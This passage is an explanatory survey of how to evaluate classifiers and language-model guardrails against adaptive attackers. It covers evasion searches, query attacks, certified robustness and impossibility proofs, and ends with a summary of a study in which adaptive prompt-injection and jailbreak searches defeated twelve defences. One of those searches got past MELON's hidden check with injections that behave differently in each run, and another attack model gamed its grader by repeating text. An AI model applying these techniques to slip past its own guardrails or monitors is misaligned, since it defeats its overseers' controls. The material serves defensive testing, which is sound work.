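Classifiers also lack a hardness assumption. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking an encryption method would require solving a mathematical problem they believe is infeasible. Nobody has tied getting spam past a filter to such a problem. The malware author in the earlier example had 9,880 combinations of edits to try, whereas a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A cryptographer can therefore demand that an attacker have almost no advantage over guessing, while someone assessing a classifier may have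 to accept an r* as high as 2/5.

### Does an unlimited attacker always win?

Carlini and colleagues require a defence to come with a stated attacker model, because an unconstrained attacker could defeat any classifier, for example by changing the parameters stored inside a neural network. This requirement answers the objection that the worst case is always total failure. Without a stated attacker model, a claim that the defence is secure is either impossible or trivial to refute.

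The worst case can be informative when the attacker's limit is stated. In the 40-edit example, the malware author needed three edits to get the score below the detector's threshold of 0.90. An attacker limited to two edits can lower the score only to 0.91, so the detector blocks the program even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. The claim that the detector can withstand any two of these 40 edits to this program is precise, and a single counterexample would refute it. An attack that uses an edit outside the 40 would be worth knowing about, but it would not contradict the claim.

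The limit can also be a minimum amount of harm. Cárdenas and Baras discuss wireless devices that share a channel and are supposed to wait a random time before transmitting. A selfish device waits less to get more than its share. A device that shortens its wait only slightly is almost impossible to tell from an honest one, but it does little damage. The assessment therefore covers only devices that take at least a chosen multiple of their fair share, and measures how many observations the detector needs, on average, to catch the one hardest to detect.

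Real attackers need not stay within T. The wireless assessment assumes that a device chooses each waiting time independently of the others, so it might not cover a device that varies its behaviour over time. Cárdenas and Baras warn that the first thing an attacker will do is violate a classifier's assumptions. They advise designers to make as few assumptions as possible and to test how well those hold up under attack.

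### Does secrecy protect a classifier?

Another objection is that giving the attacker full knowledge makes a test unfair, because secrecy does protect systems in practice. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, as in the 40-edit example, but they reject using secrecy as the main protection.

The full-knowledge test is still useful because it gives a lower bound on the detector's performance. An attacker who knows everything can do anything a less informed attacker can, by ignoring the extra information. If the detector withstands the best full-knowledge attack, it will also withstand anyone with the same capabilities and less knowledge. But a detector that withstands uninformed attackers may fail as soon as they learn more. The bound depends on finding the best attack, which testers can usually only approximate.

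Any extra protection from secrecy ends when the secret gets out. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), an insider could leak a model, or someone with a device that runs it could recover it by reverse engineering. Suppose a detector catches 95% of disguised files while its parameters are secret and 40% once attackers know them. If the parameters leak and the vendor takes three months to notice, the detector catches about 81% of disguised files that year, assuming attacks are spread evenly over the year. Secrecy helps in this example, but to know how much, the vendor needs both detection rates and some idea of how likely a leak is.

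Secrecy can also change who looks for weaknesses. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model a contest between hackers who report the flaws they find and hackers who exploit them. Closed systems take more effort to examine than open ones, and hackers who exploit flaws tend to gain more from finding one. Suppose examining a closed system takes effort worth 20 units, and a flaw is worth 10 units to someone who would report it and 100 to someone who would sell it. Then only the seller has a reason to look. They prove that, with enough hackers, any closed system is more likely than any open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them.

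Their result concerns systems in general and rests on assumptions that may not hold for classifiers. The proof requires that at least some of the well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost. The model also treats a flaw as harmless if the first person to find it reports it, because the owner can then fix it. A software company can often correct a faulty line of code, but a classifier's developer may have to retrain the whole model, and the new version may still make the same mistake.

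## How is the damage from the strongest attack estimated?

To calculate a worst case, a tester needs to find the strongest attack that the attacker model allows, but there are usually too many attacks to try them all. A spammer who may add or disguise any five words from a list of 1,000 has about 8 trillion combinations. Testers therefore treat evasion as an optimisation problem and look for the permitted change that helps the attacker most.

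### The best change to a message

Write s(x) for the hostile score of an input x, t for the threshold at or above which the classifier blocks it, and c(x, x′) for the cost of turning x into x′. As before, Φ(x) contains every input that the attacker could turn x into. If the attacker has a fixed allowance k, the tester looks for

the x′ in Φ(x) with the lowest s(x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ k

If the tester instead wants to know how large an allowance the attacker needs, the problem becomes

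the x′ in Φ(x) with the lowest c(x, x′), subject to s(x′) < t

Lowd and Meek call the cost of this cheapest x′ the minimal adversarial cost.

Suppose a spam message scores 5.0 and the filter blocks anything that scores 3.0 or more. The spammer can change four words, which would lower the score by 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The largest change alone brings the score down only to 3.8, but the two largest together bring it to 2.9, so the spammer needs at least two changes. Because this filter adds up a number for each word, choosing the largest reductions first always lowers the score as much as possible for a given number of changes.

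The answer can change if some words matter more to the spammer. If the largest reduction comes from deleting the product's name, the spammer might give that deletion a weight of five and every other change a weight of one. The three other changes together lower the score only to 3.4, so the spammer has to delete the name. The successful attack with the lowest total weight deletes the name and makes the 0.9 change, for a total of six.

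A tester who knows the smallest change that gets each hostile message in a test set past the filter can calculate the detection rate at any allowance. The rate is the share of messages that need a larger change than the allowance permits. For example, if five spam messages need at least 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 word changes to get through, the filter detects all five when the spammer changes nothing. Its detection rate falls to 60% with an allowance of one change, 40% with two, 20% with three or four, and 0% with five.

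### Ways of searching

For most classifiers, no simple rule like "largest reduction first" gives the best attack, so testers use search methods that differ in the access they need.

A gradient method needs the classifier's parameters and a score that varies smoothly with the features. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. The tester moves the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score, brings it back within the permitted limits if necessary, and repeats. Each gradient calculation covers every feature, which is a great advantage for an image with 3,072 colour values. Biggio and colleagues found that simple gradient descent was enough to evade support vector machines (SVMs), which are classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They tested the attack on handwritten digits and on a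 detector of malicious PDF files.

A gradient method returns an altered input and its score, but another altered input may score lower. The method can stop where every small step raises the score, even though a larger change would lower it further. For malware, it can also return feature values that no working file has.

Query-based methods need only the classifier's outputs. If the classifier returns scores, the tester can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes 3,073 queries for the same image, including one for the original. If it returns only decisions, the tester can find the boundary between a blocked input and an allowed one by testing the midpoint, then repeating this on the half where the decision changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. These methods produce an altered input and a query count, which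 indicates how much feedback a real attacker would need.

Other search methods try edits and keep those that help. They suit decision trees, whose scores change in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They also let the tester edit real files and check that each version still runs. But a search that keeps only edits that help on their own will miss edits that work only in combination.

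An exhaustive search tests every combination, so it can't miss one. The malware author in the earlier example had 40 possible edits, which can be made one or two at a time in 820 ways. Testing all 820 versions would show whether the detector withstands any one or two of the edits. Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of edits grows, because there are about 848 million ways to choose ten edits from 40.

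### The security evaluation curve

Biggio and colleagues turn these searches into a repeatable test. The designer first defines the attack scenario, using the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The designer then states how the attack would change the data, including what share of the hostile inputs the attacker manipulates and how the manipulated ones differ from the originals. If no formula describes the manipulated inputs, the designer simulates an attack and uses the results as a sample.

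The designer then builds training and test sets that contain these changes. An evasion scenario changes only the hostile test inputs, while a poisoning scenario might change only the training set. The designer trains and tests the classifier as usual, repeating the test at each attack strength. Plotting performance against attack strength gives the security evaluation curve, and the point at zero strength is the result of a conventional test.

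Biggio and colleagues applied the procedure to spam filters, using emails from a public 2007 collection. They trained on the earliest 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. They compared a linear SVM with logistic regression, another method that gives each word a weight, and trained each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words as features. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add or disguise up to a set number of words in each spam message.

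The measure of performance was the area under the ROC curve for false alarm rates up to 10%. The eight filters performed very similarly without an attack, so a conventional test gave no reason to prefer any of them. As the spammer was allowed more word changes, their performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words did best throughout. All eight reached zero between 30 and 50 word changes. At that point a filter missed every spam message, even with its threshold low enough to block a tenth of legitimate mail.

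The attack therefore broke a tie between the filters rather than reversing a clear ranking. Since the filters were linear and every change counted equally, the spammer's best strategy was again to start with the changes that lowered the spam score most, so the curves show the true worst case for that scenario. The scenario was artificial. Biggio and colleagues changed the lists of words that the filters used as input, not the emails, and did not check whether a message with 50 altered words could still persuade anyone to buy.

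The ranking did reverse in a poisoning experiment on a network intrusion detector. The detector learned what normal traffic looks like from 20,000 packets, and the designer had to choose how closely its model should follow individual packets. The closer fit performed slightly better without an attack. The attacker then added harmless packets with the same byte frequencies as planned intrusions, so that the detector would learn to treat those frequencies as normal. Once the added packets made up about 1% of the training data, the closer fit performed worse than the looser one, which was hardly affected until the added packets exceeded 30%. A designer who thinks an attacker could reach 1% should therefore choose the looser fit, even though it performs slightly worse without an attack.

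A simulation can also exaggerate an attack. In a third experiment, Biggio and colleagues tested a system that checks a person's identity with both a face scan and a fingerprint. At a setting where the system wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors, a fake face raised that share to 10%, and a fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%. They assumed that the fakes would score exactly as well as the real person's face or finger, which they acknowledged may be too pessimistic. If someone can make a good enough copy of one, the result contradicts the common belief that an impostor would have to fake both.

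### Bounds from attacks and proofs

If an attack gets a message past a detector by changing four words, the minimum number of changes needed is at most four. It may be lower, because the tester may have missed an attack that needs fewer changes. The detection rate measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case detection rate, as long as a real attacker could make the same changes. If the tester's attack is weak, the worst-case rate may be far below the measured one.

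If a tester can prove that no permitted set of three changes gets a hostile message through, the attacker needs more than three changes. The share of hostile messages with such a proof, for a given number of allowed changes, is a lower bound on the worst-case detection rate. The actual rate may be higher, because the tester can fail to find a proof even when no attack exists.

In the example with five spam messages, suppose a tester doesn't know that the messages need at least 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 changes to get past the filter. The tester's attack gets them through with 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 changes. A separate method proves that the filter still catches them after up to 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 changes.

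| Word changes allowed | Proved detection rate | True worst case | Detection rate under the tester's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The tester sees only the second and fourth columns. For an allowance of three changes, the tester can report that the worst-case detection rate is between 20% and 40%. A better attack might lower the 40% figure, and a better proof might raise the 20% figure. Most tests of classifiers report only the result under attack, so a reader can't tell how much lower the true worst-case rate might be.

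### Certified robustness

A classifier is certifiably robust on an input if someone has proved that no permitted change to the input will alter the classifier's decision. This is easy to prove for a linear filter. The message that scored 5.0 will still score at least 3.8 after any single change, because the largest reduction available is 1.2. It is therefore certified against one change but not two.

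A certifier can analyze a neural network by calculating with ranges instead of exact values. From the limits on each feature, it calculates the highest and lowest value that each part of the network could produce, including the lowest possible final score. The input is certified if that score is at or above the threshold. The ranges grow at each step because they allow combinations of values that could never occur together, so the calculated minimum may be much lower than any score an attacker could reach.

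Another approach is to design the classifier so that a limit on the damage is easy to prove. Suppose a spam filter permanently assigns every word to one of 15 groups, runs a separate classifier on each group, and follows the majority decision. Adding or deleting a word can affect only the classifier for that word's group. If 12 of the 15 classifiers label a message as spam, four changes will leave at least eight that do, which is still a majority. The message is therefore certified against any four additions or deletions, even by a spammer who knows every parameter. However, each classifier uses only about a fifteenth of the vocabulary, so it is likely to make more errors on ordinary mail.

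The certificate depends on which changes count. Replacing a word means deleting one and adding another, which may affect two groups, so the same message is certified against only two replacements. It isn't certified against a spammer who rewrites the whole message or puts the text in an image.

The same problem arises with malware. A detector could divide a program file by position into 15 blocks of bytes, classify each one, and take the majority decision. Overwriting one byte would affect only one block, but inserting a byte near the start would shift everything after it and might change the result for all 15. A certificate that covers only overwritten bytes would therefore not cover attacks that insert unused code.

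A certified detection rate also needs to be reported with a false alarm rate, because a useless filter that blocks every message has a certified detection rate of 100% at any allowance.

One difficulty with guardrails on large language models, the classifiers and rules that block forbidden prompts or answers, is stating what to prove. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers guards that inspect a model's output. A simple program can enforce a list of banned phrases without error, but rules about meaning or effect are much harder to enforce. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every piece of code, whether running it would ever perform a harmful action. That would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no general method can do.

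Amer and colleagues therefore recommend writing such a requirement as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and adversary. They also point out that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as deleting a file, if it sees every action in advance and can stop it. This guarantee doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, because the monitor would again have to judge what the text means or does.

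### How many queries does an attacker need?

A small change that would get an attack past the system is a threat only if the attacker can find it. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find such a change if they see only "blocked" or "allowed" and start with one example of each.

For a linear classifier whose features can take any numerical value, they proved that an attacker can get as close to the minimal cost as desired with a number of queries that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the other quantities that describe the problem. The attacker starts with the blocked example and changes its features one at a time to match the allowed one, until the decision flips. The last feature changed must affect the score, so the attacker uses it to find an input just on the allowed side of the boundary, then varies every other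 feature to measure how strongly each one affects the score. The final attack changes only the feature that lowers the score most for its cost.

Spam filters often record only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that it can then be computationally very hard to tell whether a given word matters. If every word change counts equally, an attacker can still get through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning all of the filter's weights. The attacker starts from a message the filter allows and brings it closer to the intended spam by undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still allows the result.

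Lowd and Meek tested an improved version of this attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight. Each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker could change words from one of three lists, and they ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list.

| Words available | Filter | Median word changes | Median queries | Most queries |
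|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

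More than half of the attacks made at most 17% more changes than necessary, and none made over 50% more. A shorter word list greatly reduced the number of queries but required slightly more changes. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it gave large weights to more words, so a few changes could lower the score substantially.

These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the decision (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could probably overcome this by changing the subject line or starting from different messages. They also expected an attacker who used knowledge of spam to need fewer queries, since they had designed the method to be easy to analyse.

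*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose blocked inputs or allowed inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that allow everything within a certain distance of a central point.

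When the blocked region is convex, their method narrows an upper and a lower bound at the same time. Suppose the attacker knows that the minimal cost of evasion lies between 1 and 1,000 units. The attacker picks a cost in between and tests each feature separately, increasing it and then decreasing it by as much as that cost allows. If the classifier allows any of these inputs, the attacker has found a lower-cost evasion and a new upper bound. If it blocks them all, it also blocks every mixture of them because the region is convex, and these mixtures include every input at or below that cost. The attacker has then proved a new lower bound using only queries.

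With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. An attacker who always tries the geometric mean of the two bounds needs at most seven rounds, or 14,000 queries, to get within 10% of the minimal cost. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features. A faster version of their method comes fairly close to that limit. A defender can't rely on a complicated boundary for protection, because the attacker doesn't have to map it.

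The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how cost is measured. The example adds up the changes to each feature. If cost is instead the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features when the blocked region is convex. When the allowed region is convex, a random-sampling method needs only polynomially many queries for any convex measure of cost.

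All of these results assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of feature values, and faces a classifier that doesn't change during the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may not meet these conditions. Their method also starts from the message that the attacker wants to send and submits many variants of it, which could make the attacker's intentions obvious to anyone who checks the queries. The guarantees also don't carry over to most modern prompt classifiers, because the regions that a neural network blocks and allows are not generally convex.

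### Can a prompt always get through?

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, May 2026), applies a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that a consistent finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement about arithmetic.

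In a preprint of the article from December 2025, Vassilev considers the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt can make a longer one that should also be blocked. The proof uses the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

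A program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which it finds a valid proof of the statement. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number itself, which takes few digits to write, so the whole program is shorter than n when n is large enough. If it printed a prompt x, it would be a short program that prints x, and the statement it had just verified would be false. So no such proof can exist, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

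Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy" doesn't follow from this. The statement that can't be proved is about the length of programs that print a prompt, and has no bearing on whether a guardrail would let the prompt through. Every prompt in the proof comes from the set that the policy blocks.

Suppose a guardrail blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". It blocks infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies to it, and some true statements about the lengths of programs that print those prompts can't be proved. Yet the guardrail enforces its rule perfectly by scanning for the word. People can still ask about explosives in other words because the rule poorly describes what its author wanted to block, not because of incompleteness.

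The preprint includes a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Its proof has the same gap. In the proof, the theorem also counts as satisfied when the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, but failing to prove a false statement is not a limitation. Because the length limit makes the number of prompts finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect guardrail. Amer and colleagues make the equivalent point about outputs of limited length. Nobody could compile such a list in practice, but its existence contradicts a claim that perfect guardrails are mathematically impossible for these systems.

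Amer and colleagues prove that if a language model can produce any finite text, and no program can decide which texts a policy forbids, every guardrail makes infinitely many errors. A guardrail can still block every forbidden text, for example by blocking everything, but it must then also block infinitely many permitted texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. A finite blacklist can't cover every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour, because infinitely many programs behave that way. A general rule can cover infinitely many programs, but the paper also proves that no rule a computer can apply will block all the dangerous ones and nothing else.

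A guardrail that makes infinitely many errors can still err rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any fixed pattern of ordinary use and any error rate above zero, some guardrail blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts with a probability below that rate. It allows only the permitted texts in a large enough finite collection of likely texts. As with the list of forbidden prompts, proving that such a guardrail exists doesn't provide a way to build it.

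Knowing that a successful attack exists is also not enough to judge how hard it is to find. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that allows only two inputs. An attacker who already has one may want the other because it would serve them much better, but the classifier's answers give no hint of which input it is. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs, so an attacker who tried a billion a second would need about 20 trillion years on average to find it. Against the linear spam filters, by contrast, the attacker often found a nearly optimal message within a few tens of thousands of queries.

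Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works. Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover from successful attacks, aiming to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, but experience supports it better than the proof does. The preprint cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

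Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α·σ·λ, where α is the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ is the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ is the minimum loss from each such output. Suppose one use in 10,000 is adversarial and each success costs $50,000. Over a million uses, the expected loss is at least $50,000 if 1% of adversarial attempts succeed, and at least $5 million if they all do. A proof that some successful prompt exists is consistent with either figure, so the tester still has to estimate σ by attacking the system.

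## Why do security tests miss strong attacks?

Attacking a guardrail gives only a lower bound on σ, the adversary's chance of success, and the true value can be far higher. Several defences for language models had reported attack success rates near zero, until other researchers used stronger attacks and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Weak tests tend to go wrong in a few familiar ways, most of which predate language models.

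### Fixed sets of attacks

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. It is easy to run and repeat, so it is a reasonable way to check that a new version of a system is no worse than the last. But the attacks were collected because they worked against an earlier system, and developers of later systems have often seen them. A prompt classifier that had memorised the 500 jailbreaks in a test would catch all of them but could miss every new one.

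Many recent static tests concern prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, hoping that a language model will follow them when it reads the text while working for a user. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on selected cases from existing benchmarks. No attack succeeded, even against the undefended model, so the test couldn't show whether the defences helped. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 20% with a defence called MELON, 7.5% with two others and 2.5% with one called CaMeL. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests as few as 40 cases, so the difference between 17.5% and 20% means little.

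### Attacks built for a different defence

Suppose a spam filter's designer adds a step that corrects misspellings before the filter counts words. An old attack program that disguises words by misspelling them will now fail every time. A spammer who knows about the new step will use synonyms instead, which the step doesn't change. The old program's failure shows that the spelling step works, but not how well the filter will do against that spammer.

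An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues say that running existing attacks, even the best available, with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them on older defences. They regard resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. They also warn against testing only with the attacks used in training, since the classifier may have learned to stop only those.

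In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that language model researchers have forgotten these lessons. They say developers test their defences either with old attack prompts or with a general-purpose search that isn't adapted to the defence and often uses little compute.

### Searches that stop too early

A search that needs 1,000 tries to find an attack will find nothing if the tester stops at 100. Testers have a strong incentive to stop early when each try takes a lot of compute. GCG, a well-known method that uses gradients to choose text to add to a prompt, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each. That is 256,000 queries to optimise about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

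Even without a long search, an attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed, so a test that allows only one attempt can badly underestimate a persistent attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder than others.

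Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps as a simple check. If the success rate rises, the search had not finished. A flat success rate is weaker evidence that it had, because the search may be stuck.

### Hidden gradients

A defence can also stop a search by removing the information that guides it. Suppose the developer of the malware detector with the 0.90 threshold makes it output 1 for any program that scores 0.90 or more and 0 for anything else. A small edit now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient method has no direction to follow. But the detector makes the same decisions as before, so every disguise that used to work still does. This is called gradient masking, and developers can cause it unintentionally, for example by adding a processing step that has no useful gradient.

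Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attack. Researchers usually can't calculate the true risk, but they can use a stronger attack to find a minimum value for the obscurity. Uesato and colleagues used a method that needs no gradient. It nudges all of an image's pixel values at once, each randomly up or down, then makes the opposite nudges and compares the two scores. Averaging these comparisons over many sets of random nudges gives a direction in which to change the image. The nudges are larger than the infinitesimal changes that define a gradient, so the method can work where the gradient is useless.

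They attacked five defences for image classifiers with it, or with ordinary gradients where those worked. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Under 47% |
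| Processing with no usable gradient | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random processing | ImageNet | 36% | Under 1% |
| High-level Guided Denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

Only adversarial training kept most of its measured accuracy. It trains the classifier on attacks that the developer recomputes as the model changes, so the training itself is adaptive. Attacks transferred from another classifier can be as misleading as masked gradients. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transferred attack but had 0% accuracy when they attacked it directly.

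Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reached similar conclusions the same year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which found that many defences contained parts that merely masked the gradient. This work produced a useful warning sign. If an attack that uses gradients does worse than one that doesn't, the defence is probably masking its gradients, because the attack with more information should nearly always do better. Randomised defences can defeat gradient-free attacks too, so the absence of this sign doesn't rule out masking.

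### Graders that can be fooled

Testers can easily tell whether an attack on a spam filter succeeded by checking whether the message reached the inbox. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is harder, and testers often leave that to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that this makes it unclear whether new attacks succeed more often or are just better at exploiting the grading model.

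Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested how easily someone can manipulate LLM graders. They took deliberately poor answers and altered them with 15 kinds of attack. On translation, the best attack raised the grader's score in 94.55% of cases, after allowing for any real change in quality, though this figure counts even tiny rises. When the grader had to choose between the altered answer and a good reference answer, it failed to choose the reference 51.06% of the time. These graders judged quality rather than safety, so the rates may not carry over to safety graders, but those are also models that read text from the system under attack.

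A grader that calls a harmful answer safe hides a successful attack. A grader that calls a safe answer harmful can hide one too, if a program uses the grader to guide its search for attacks. Suppose 2 of 1,000 candidate prompts really work, and the grader marks both as successful, along with 1% of the rest. That gives about 12 apparent successes, of which about 10 are false. If the search stops at the first one and a person later rejects it, the tester will probably record a failure even though two of the candidates work.

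One of Nasr and colleagues' attack programs learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The score was no use for judging the defence, so they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

### Combining attacks

Suppose a tester tries a classifier on ten hostile items. Attack A gets items 1 to 4 past the classifier, and attack B gets items 3 to 6 past it. The classifier still blocks six items under either attack alone, so the tester could report 60% robustness. But an attacker who has both attacks can get items 1 to 6 past the classifier, so its robustness against that attacker is at most 40%.

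Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each item before averaging:

robustness = average over items x of ( min over attacks a of f(a(x)) )

Here f is 1 if the classifier still blocks the item after the attack and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging each attack's results and then picking the lowest average gives the misleading 60%.

Adding an attack helps only if it defeats items that the other attacks don't. If B had also defeated items 1 to 4, the combined figure would have stayed at 60%, and if it had defeated items 5 to 8, the figure would have dropped to 20%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can try both attacks on the same item. An attacker who gets only one attempt and has to pick an attack at random succeeds 40% of the time in each of these cases, even when trying both would succeed 60% or 80% of the time.

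### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published their study in October 2025. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
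- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The study considers white-box access and two kinds of black-box access, one that returns scores for the possible outputs and one that returns only the final output. Every attacker has plenty of computing power, because the aim was to find out whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break.

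All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores them, keeps the promising ones and uses the results to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used only against RPO. They consider gradient methods for text still unreliable.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed a prompt, saw the response and its score, and tried again, for five rounds a session. They ran 32 sessions for each item and updated the attacking model to favour whatever had scored well.
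- The search attack kept a pool of past attempts. A language model rewrote some of them at each step, and another gave each result a mark from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed in their own injections and watched what the agent did.

The researchers chose attacks for each defence instead of running every attack on every defence. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and in every case they tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel it did badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them. A tester who had stopped after the early rounds would have concluded that the defence was sound.

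The contrast between static and adaptive tests is clearest for MetaSecAlign. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools such as email and a calendar while reading text that may contain injections. Nasr and colleagues measured a 5% success rate with AgentDojo's fixed attack and 96% with their adaptive search.

They ran the same pair of tests on seven other defences. The table shows attack success rates with two of the underlying models:

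| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
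| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so anyone could have added a useless defence and truthfully reported a 0% attack success rate.

Nasr and colleagues say that their results are not meant to compare defences, so PIGuard's leading result in the table does not show that it is the best defence. The benchmarks and attacks differed across the study. Even within this table, results varied a lot between runs of the search, and the Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the detector made impossible. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% without a defence to 39%.

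Attacks on MELON show how much it can help an attacker to know how a defence works. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection, so MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, a search that used no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. When the attacker knew how MELON works, the search soon produced injections that were conditional on which run they were in, and its success rate rose to 95%. Hiding the design therefore gave only limited protection.

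At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a single run of the search with everyone who tried a scenario, often a large group. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. Individual submissions also rarely succeeded. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. Even after that large reduction, about one in 250 submissions succeeded, and a crowd can easily make 250 submissions.

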